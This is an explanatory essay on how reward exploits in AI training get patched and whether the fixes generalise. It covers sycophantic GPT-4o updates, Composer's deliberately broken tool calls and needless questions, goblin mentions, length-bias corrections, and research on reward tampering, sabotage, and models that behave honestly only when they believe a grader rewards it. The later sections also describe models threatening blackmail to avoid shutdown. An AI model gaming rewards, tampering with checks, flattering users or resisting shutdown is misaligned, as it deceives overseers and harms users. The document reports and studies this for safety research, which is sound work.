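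The pass rates, however, suggest that only one of the 30 final plans complied. They presumably give the share of plans that satisfied every patch in the last round, and 17% is one plan in a group of six. The patches may have blocked nearly all the exploits this model could produce, or they may have become so strict that an honest plan would have failed too. Zhong and colleagues' loop for coding benchmarks checked that honest solutions still passed, but SocioHack's procedure does not. When all six plans fail, they also all earn zero reward, so the model learns nothing from that round.

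### Levelling scores and rising counts

A flat best score and a rising loophole count can look contradictory, but they answer different questions. The best score so far shows how much the most profitable strategy earned. It can never fall, so it stays flat even if patches have made every remaining exploit worthless. The loophole count shows whether the search is still finding strategies that the patches allow, regardless of what they earn. An invented run shows how both can mislead:

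| Round | Score of the new exploit | Best score so far | Loopholes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 3 | 150 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 4 | 90 | 1,000 | 4 |

If an honest plan scores 100, the first three patches were enough, because the fourth exploit scores less than the honest plan, even though the count still rises. If an honest plan scores 50, the model can still gain by cheating in round 4, although the best score has been flat since round 1. To tell which case applies, we need the score of the best honest plan under the same patches, which the long-run results don't include. Those results do show that later exploits usually gained less than early ones, so the patches reduced the most that the model could gain.

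### Patching drug-patent law

The drug-patent environment is based on the Hatch–Waxman Act, the American law on approving generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of brand-name ones. Brand-name companies list their patents in a government register called the Orange Book. If a company promptly sues a generic competitor over a listed patent, the regulator cannot approve the competitor's drug for up to 30 months. The delay is automatic, so a company can profit from listing a patent that doesn't belong in the register, which is the central incentive Ruhlen (2026) describes in *Game Recognizes Game*.

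The researchers compared the order of the patches in the simulation with the order of real reforms:

| Patches in the simulation | Reforms in the United States |
|---|---|
| First, a limit of one 30-month delay | In 2003, Congress allowed only one such delay per generic application |
| Next, limits on delays and payments agreed in settlements | In 2013, the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* that antitrust law applies to such payments |
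| Later, limits on extending protection through reformulated drugs, on lawsuits per drug, and on moving patients to a new version | Bills in Congress would restrict some of these practices, but none had become law when the paper appeared |

In the settlements in the second row, a brand-name company pays a competitor to stay off the market for a time. The 2013 reform was a court ruling, not an amendment, and it opened these payments to legal challenge without setting a limit on them.

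The matching order is weak evidence of anything general, though the resemblance is striking. With only two dated reforms, a random order would match half the time. Both reforms also long predate the model's training, so its training data may have described them. The paper calls the match a tendency that may not hold elsewhere.

The real history is also a record of patching. Before 2003, a company that obtained four delays in a row could block a competitor for up to ten years. The reform cut that to 30 months. Like the rule in the invented boat race that rewards each target only once, the reform removed the reward for repetition. But here the first delay was already part of the problem, and the reform kept it. More than two decades later, Ruhlen still describes the prospect of a 30-month block as a reason to list ineligible patents. Withholding the delay until someone had checked that the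 patent was eligible would have addressed the cause.

### Does the process settle?

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* concludes that the contest between loopholes and patches "does not converge to stability". The continuing discovery of loopholes supports this for the procedure tested, at least over 100 rounds, but not for patching in general, because no patch in the experiment could change what earned points. The paper says that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward function. A direct test would run the same environments twice, once with written constraints and once with repairs to the rubric, and compare how often new exploits beat honest plans.

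The quality of the patches also matters. Gemini wrote each one in response to a single exploit, and the researchers found that such patches were only moderately effective against the wider family of exploits. A lawyer who understood the mechanism might have written broader constraints and needed fewer of them. Gemini also scored the plans, so a blind spot in the model could have affected both the patches and the reward.

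Another experiment helps to explain which loophole a model exploits next after a symptom patch. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with a language model as the judge. The judges they tested could accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues first taught the model to produce 14 such patterns occasionally. They then calculated each pattern's "exposure", the expected number of rewarded uses per training step, by multiplying how often the model produced the pattern by how often the judge accepted it.

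For example, a pattern that appears in 2% of 256 answers and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that appears in 1% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The model should exploit the first pattern sooner, and turn to the second if a patch blocks the first. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule and recorded their predictions in advance. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of the four runs, while the judge's error rate alone predicted it in none.

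The same reasoning may explain why old mechanisms survived in SocioHack. By the time a patch targeted a mechanism, training had already made plans that used it common, so the model's most likely way to exploit the new rules while complying with them was probably a slightly reworded version of one of those plans.

It also suggests how symptom patches could appear to converge. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs of 300 steps, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. But in three further runs, patterns with starting exposures between 0.89 and 1.46 took over after another exploit had spread. A series of patches could therefore leave only exploits that are too rare for the model to learn at first, and one of them could still spread later in training.

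## Reward changes in assistants used by the public

Companies seldom publish the rewards they use to train public assistants. Outsiders learn about revisions to those rewards mostly from the companies' own accounts of what went wrong, which include far fewer measurements than are available for the simulated cases.

### How an update made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour OpenAI calls sycophancy.

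OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training behind the update. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer, and the weight on each affects the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

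An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone changing the restraint. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on user ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.10. Two teams then each propose a change that moves 15 points of weight to user ratings. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.025, so both pass their tests. Together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

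OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the reward. A model that had learned to earn good ratings by flattering people would therefore do well on both the reward and the A/B test.

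Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. The release finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. These changes could catch the same failure if it recurred, and the expert testers might catch a different one. But the rollback only restored the old reward, so it gave no evidence about whether a revised reward would remain reliable.

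### Penalising flattery in GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that answers were scored for sycophancy during training and the scores were used as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

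The result on real traffic is more convincing because nobody chose those messages to resemble the known problem. But both results depend on how OpenAI measures sycophancy, and the card doesn't specify whether the grader used for testing was separate from the one used in training. If the same grader was used for both, the model could have learned kinds of flattery that the grader doesn't detect and still scored just as well. The card also doesn't specify whether user ratings were still part of the reward. If they were, the new score was a symptom patch, since agreeing with users could still increase the reward.

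Outsiders can't easily track the sycophancy score in newer models. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) nor its update, *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), has a section on sycophancy. Both report on emotional reliance, a related problem that OpenAI described in the GPT-5 card as harder to measure. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

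The July card tests this area with simulated users who try to draw out bad responses over a long conversation. It gives the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% |

Scores rose over three versions and then dropped sharply with GPT-5.5. The card doesn't explain the drop, and these models differ in much more than their rewards. Still, a behaviour that a company has largely corrected in one version can evidently return in the next, so improvements should be measured again after every training run.

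OpenAI has also added a check that might have caught the GPT-4o problem. The new model rewrites the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and another model labels the results. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. This check is closer to a fresh attack than a fixed test set is, because the conversations cover whatever people ask. But only the last reply is new, so the check can't show how a conversation would develop if the new model had been flattering the user from the start.

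### Composer's live training on user feedback

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Composer is the model it trains for that agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training it on live use. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no serious decline. A full cycle takes about five hours, so training can find new ways to exploit the reward several times a day.

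The first exploit Cursor describes involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but a quirk in the reward meant that Composer was never discouraged from asking more. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

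Jackson and colleagues present the two cases as separate examples, without dates, and don't report that the first fix led to the second exploit.

The two exploits have the same structure. Suppose a successful edit earns 1, a failed one loses 1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. Trying earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example or an unpunished question earns 0. Counting broken calls as failures is a cause patch for the first exploit, because a broken call then loses 1. Questions still earn 0, and this is harder to fix because, unlike broken calls, they are sometimes useful. A flat penalty on them would encourage Composer to edit when it ought to ask.

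Cursor published a chart of the edit rate but no figures on how often Composer's questions were needless after the change. The edit rate could hold steady even if the model asked needless questions and made careless edits. In Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5 versions, users' projects kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits with live training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These figures cover live training as a whole and don't isolate the effect of either patch. If the first figure is based on the share of edits that survive, the question exploit could even improve it, because a model that avoids risky edits would have fewer of its edits undone.

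Even a correct patch can have little effect on long tasks. In its account of a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls barely changes the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act there as it would have with the hint. This corrects the individual action without relying on its effect on the total reward.

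Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but harder to hide. People trying to finish their work will object when a model cheats, whereas a simulation just gives it a higher score. This argument is plausible for failures that users notice, such as missing code, but less reassuring about flattery, because the people who tried the faulty GPT-4o seemed to like it.

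### Goblins from a personality reward

Users noticed that ChatGPT had started mentioning goblins and gremlins more often, mostly in metaphors. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality that was meant to be playful and enthusiastic.

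The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training answers to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour answers containing the words.

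OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins grew at nearly the same relative rate without them, from a much lower starting point. One likely reason is that some of the rewarded answers containing goblins became examples for later training, which made the next model more likely to mention them. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, and the investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused.

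OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words, and it filtered examples containing those words out of its training data. Removing the reward was a cause patch, but it couldn't undo what earlier models had learned or passed on. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. In Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to a symptom patch, an instruction to avoid mentioning the creatures.

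Designers usually test a patched reward by training on it, but in this case the exploit had also entered the training data, where it could persist after the reward was removed. Filtering the data for known words can remove mentions of goblins, but not habits that nobody has listed.

Outsiders can check more here than in the other two cases. They can count the words in the model's answers. OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the instruction, so anyone could see how much GPT-5.5 depended on it. But outsiders can't inspect the reward or the filtered data, and the account includes no figures for a model trained entirely after the fix.

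### Correcting the preference for long answers

For years, developers have tried to correct rewards that favour long answers. RLHF trains a reward model to predict which answers people will choose. People often prefer a longer answer because it contains more, so the reward model can learn to favour length itself, and training on that reward then produces padded answers. Rubrics can have the same effect.

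*CoLD* (2025), a paper on reward models for mathematics, lists several ways to correct a preference for longer answers. The simplest subtracts a penalty proportional to length. Another trains a separate model to capture the preference for length, so that the main model scores content. A third estimates the average reward for answers of similar length and subtracts it. The paper also includes a method that adjusts the correction for each question.

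Some reward models are public, so independent researchers can measure what these corrections achieved. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on school maths problems in *One Bias After Another*. Each model had to choose between a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either concise (about 171 words) or wordy (about 477). A sound reward model should do equally well with both versions. The oldest model did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was wordy, so the correction had overshot.

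Other surface features still affected the reward:

- **Confidence.** When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one.
- **Agreement.** On questions that a reward model could answer correctly, it still favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time if the user had suggested it.
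- **Familiar style.** Rewards correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, typically at about 0.1 but as high as 0.4 for some.

*BA-DPO* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2025, that correcting length alone leaves reward models' preference for certain formats in place.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases directly. They compared a reward model's internal activity on wordy and concise answers, found the direction in which it differed, and subtracted that component before the model calculated its reward. In the oldest model, this cut the correlation between reward and length on a separate test from 0.61 to 0.07. The method also worked for hesitant wording. It failed for agreement, because reducing agreement with users' mistakes caused other problems, such as less agreement when users were right. A bias closely tied to something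 valuable may therefore have no simple patch.

### What a length penalty changed

Those tests show which features still earned reward, but not whether correcting one feature pushes training towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training a small language model with the reward

R − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

where R is the reward model's score, a token is a word or part of one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs each.

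| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty. This is probably because expressing doubt takes extra words. At the strongest setting, a 12-token caveat lowers the score by about one point, and reward models already tend to give caveats lower scores.

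The experiment used one small model and one reward model. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model already overcorrected for length in maths, so a further penalty may have been excessive. Shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact, which could explain some of the lost accuracy without any shift towards confidence. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and the tendency to give in to users didn't change significantly.

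Lamparth and colleagues then ask how a designer could tell whether a correction had worked. They distinguish outcomes by whether true quality rises and whether another unwanted feature changes:

| | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

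They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish these four outcomes, even if the designer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof keeps the answers, the reward and the correction the same and changes only the model that training starts from. This leaves the score unchanged but can change the outcome, because a different starting model produces different answers when trained. To tell the outcomes apart, a designer has to examine answers from models optimised on the reward before and after the correction, and measure other features as well as quality. The result covers only the features the designer measures.

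One published correction for length bias fits a curve to the relation between answer length and reward across many questions, then removes that relation. Lamparth and colleagues found that this reduced the average size of the correlation across questions from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same question, the four most recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. Training compares answers to the same question, so the second measurement matters more, and the improvement in the first can mislead.

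They also surveyed 30 published corrections to preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish success. In five, including Fein and colleagues' own method, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better results from trained or selected answers but didn't track the other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on quality this way. Many of these corrections may work well, but the published tests can't rule out substitution.

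OpenAI's health tests show how much correcting for answer length can change the apparent progress of deployed models. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded with rubrics, the company subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for answers shorter than that. The figures below come from the GPT-5.6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

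| Model | Average characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted one. OpenAI applies this correction to the test but doesn't disclose in the cards whether its training rewards include anything similar, so outsiders can't tell why answers became shorter. Some evidence goes against the trade-off that Lamparth and colleagues observed. GPT-5.6 Sol gave shorter health answers than GPT-5.5, and when OpenAI tested both on past ChatGPT conversations, the newer model concealed its uncertainty less often, by about 10%.

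## Whether correcting one exploit changes behaviour in new situations

Suppose a model learns during training to pass coding tasks by overwriting the tests. The developers move the tests to a separate machine, where the model can't edit them, and train until the cheating stops. A customer then gives the model a project whose tests it can edit. The model gets no reward there, so its behaviour depends on what it learned in training. It may have learned to write working code, or only that overwriting tests no longer earns reward in training.

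A correction to a model generalises if the model behaves better in situations the correction didn't cover, including ones where nothing scores it. This differs from a reward generalising, which means that the reward still ranks behaviour correctly with other learners and in other environments. Repairing a reward doesn't guarantee a change in the model's disposition, meaning how it tends to act across situations. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI testing their own models, because outsiders seldom have access to the training environments or to versions saved partway through training.

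### From flattery to reward tampering

In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model from the Claude 2 generation on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways. It could earn reward at first by agreeing with a user's politics or praising poor work, and later by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work.

The final test, which was not part of the training, gave the model access to a copy of the code that calculated its own reward. A model that had not been trained on exploits never rewrote this code in 100,000 attempts. The model trained on exploits rewrote it in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change.

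Denison and colleagues then retrained the model to stop exploiting the early tasks, which substantially reduced reward tampering but did not eliminate it. Correcting flattery therefore also reduced a much more serious behaviour that the retraining did not target, so the exploits shared something that training could weaken. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the exploitable tasks did not prevent the tampering either.

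The researchers built the tasks to reward exploitation, so the rates don't predict what ordinary training would produce. A developer could also easily mistake a partial correction for a complete one, because at a tampering rate of 0.14%, a check of 500 attempts has about an even chance of finding none.

### Safety training that worked only in chat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in coding environments that the company had used to train real models. They first told a model about ways to cheat, either in training documents or in its instructions, then trained it in environments where they knew that cheating would work. One trick ends the program early with a signal that the grader counts as success.

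The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward in training. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

After standard RLHF safety training on chat-style conversations, the model behaved well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where it used tools and acted over several steps. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the correction had worked.

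Three remedies did better. The first was to prevent the model from cheating, which is what a successful patch to the environment does. The second was to add variety to the safety training, which had consisted only of chat. The third was inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that environment. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

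Training probably reinforces an action together with the model's interpretation of it. Rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions therefore strengthens a general willingness to break rules, but if the instructions permit cheating, as in inoculation, the same action counts as following them. Inoculation improved the model's disposition without repairing the reward, whereas chat-style safety training had left the disposition largely unchanged outside chat. The reward still needs a patch, because a model that cheats on 99% of its coding tasks hasn't learned to solve them.

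Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes a related approach for cases where developers can't rule out flaws in the reward. They would try to ensure that any cheating strengthens a harmless wish for reward rather than a more dangerous motive, such as a desire for long-term power. Developers would accept that some exploits will survive patching and try to limit what else the model learns from them.

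### Training on the test or on the reasons

A narrow correction can also fail when the bad behaviour didn't come from an exploit. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Claude models that took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with access to company email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

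Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all the safety data was chat without tools, and the models instead followed what they had learned from the internet and fiction about how an AI behaves in such a story. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The obvious correction was to generate thousands of similar dilemmas and train the model on examples in which the AI refused the harmful option. The researchers compared these examples with other training data, averaging results over three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

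| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

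Thousands of examples of the right action had little effect, even though the situations closely resembled the test. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better. Conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice did as well as the largest set of dilemmas resembling the test, with about 1/28 as much text.

The difference was clearer in a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, showed the same pattern. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas.

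Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn that training on cases like the test lowers the measured rate without greatly improving the model, so the developer loses a way of detecting the problem. Similarly, if a patched grader rejects the old exploit when it is replayed, its designer can wrongly conclude that the grader is fixed.

The subject of the advice data doesn't fully explain its success. As a last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act and why. A model trained on the answers without this rewriting still took harmful actions 19% of the time, barely better than with no further training. The rewriting probably improved the reasoning, but it could also have changed the answers in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that better reasoning caused the improvement.

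The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. In an experiment with a different starting model, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the texts resembled the test. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The team also made the safety environments more varied by adding descriptions of tools and more complicated background instructions, while keeping the users' requests the same. The model's behaviour in the dilemmas then improved faster, even though it never needed the tools.

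These methods change the model through its training data, and Kutasov and colleagues state that they don't claim the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. If a model that has learned good reasons for honesty is then trained in an environment where dishonesty earns more reward, that training will push it towards dishonesty.

### When a targeted correction carries over

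Training a model to correct one failure sometimes changes its behaviour more broadly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to correct ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to bypass safeguards. Each agent worked on one failure, searching the literature and training the target model for about 30 minutes at a time. It tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without reducing the model's general ability.

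The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits over several turns of conversation. They worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each spent up to eight hours on the same problem, did less well.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on blackmail. Chen and colleagues optimised against several benchmarks for the same failure, so a method that fitted the quirks of one test would have gained little on the others. The additional benchmark is also a narrower test than Anthropic's broad audit. A correction for deception can carry over to new tests of deception without affecting blackmail or sabotage.

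Deleting bad examples is a less reliable correction. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Gemini trained to imitate another model's answers. It had picked up three unwanted traits, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in the same kind of dilemma. Removing training examples that displayed such traits often worked surprisingly poorly.

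For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples did not remove the date confusion or the blackmail, but keeping the prompts and having a different model answer them removed both. The trait evidently came from something in the teacher's answers that the filter didn't detect, and OpenAI's filter for goblins has the same weakness. Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the data were responsible.

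### Learning what the grader wants

A model may stop exploiting a reward but keep reasoning about how to earn it. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, a researcher at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on the answer. The circling boat was reward hacking without reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A model can also be reward-seeking without reward hacking. For example, a coding model might notice that it could fake its test results, work out that a grader would probably catch it, and write honest code for that reason.

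That second model behaves as its developers intended, possibly because of a patch to the grader. If it later concludes that nobody is checking, it will have no reason to write honest code. Developers can't detect this from its behaviour during training, because an honest model would have behaved the same way.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour followed. They trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated a claim about what the grader rewarded as established fact. If they had simply told the model the claim, a capable model could have disbelieved it or recognised a test.

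Early trials showed a complication. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style might adopt the style because it assumed that users liked it too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and put the grader in conflict with someone else. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks and the developer prefers single ones, and in the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. The measure is

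rate of double quotes in copy 1 − rate of double quotes in copy 2

The score is positive if a model follows the grader's preference over the developer's, negative if it does the opposite, and about 0 if it ignores both.

The team tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The tests put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law over three matters of coding style. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

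Another experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the task then turned out to require it.

| What the documents taught | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
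| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The bottom row shows how strongly behaviour depended on the belief about the grader, but the second row is more relevant to patching. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it looked better than the early version on this measure. The same model broke its promise in most attempts when it held the opposite belief, and a developer who corrected the grader and saw only the 91% result would miss this.

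Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may only update a model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings. They cite an earlier study in which training against covert misbehaviour carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The usual remedy for a faulty proxy is to add situations where the proxy and the true objective differ. This may not work on a reward-seeking model, because if it correctly predicts what each new grader will reward, it earns full reward in the new situations too.

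The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to have particular preferences. It usually identified the trained preference, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In one style test, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Learning to exploit particular rewards had thus made both models more responsive to graders in general, on tasks where there was nothing to exploit.

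The o3 versions had not yet had any safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model OpenAI released. The documents also made honesty more prominent however they described the grader, which pushed the early version's rate of broken promises well below its starting level in both conditions. The difference between conditions is therefore more informative than either rate.

### Why varied training can work both ways

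Kutasov et al. and MacDiarmid et al. both found that more varied safety training helped good behaviour carry over to new situations. Researchers who model the training process expect variety to strengthen reward-seeking too.

Their starting point comes from evolutionary biology. The Price equation describes how a trait spreads through a population, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning by treating a model's possible answers as the population. In the simplest case, the change in how common a trait is after one step of training is proportional to

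Cov(s, R)

where s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, R is the answer's reward, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to earn more. The paper confirms this in a small model where everything can be calculated exactly. The reward stays the same in every run, and a trait spreads or dies out depending on whether it happens to accompany good answers.

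Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of a model's answers come from working out what the grader wants and 60% from trying to do the task. Both kinds earn 0.70 on average, except on the one task in ten that has a loophole, where grader-focused answers earn 1.00. This raises the overall average for grader-focused answers to 0.73. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.03, or 0.0072, so training makes grader-focused reasoning more common. If the designers patch every loophole, both kinds of answer earn 0.70 and the covariance falls to zero. Grader-focused reasoning then stops spreading, but its share stays near 40%. To reduce that share, training would need tasks where thinking about the grader earns less than trying to do the work, for example because the model often guesses wrongly what the grader wants.

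*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that earned reward in that round. A habit suited to one environment starts with a weight of 1,000, and a general strategy of pleasing the grader starts with a weight of 1. There is enough computation for 20 rounds.

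| Environments | Rounds in each | Weight of each local habit | Weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.05 billion | 1.05 million |
| 2 | 10 | 1.02 million | 1.05 million |
| 20 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.05 million |

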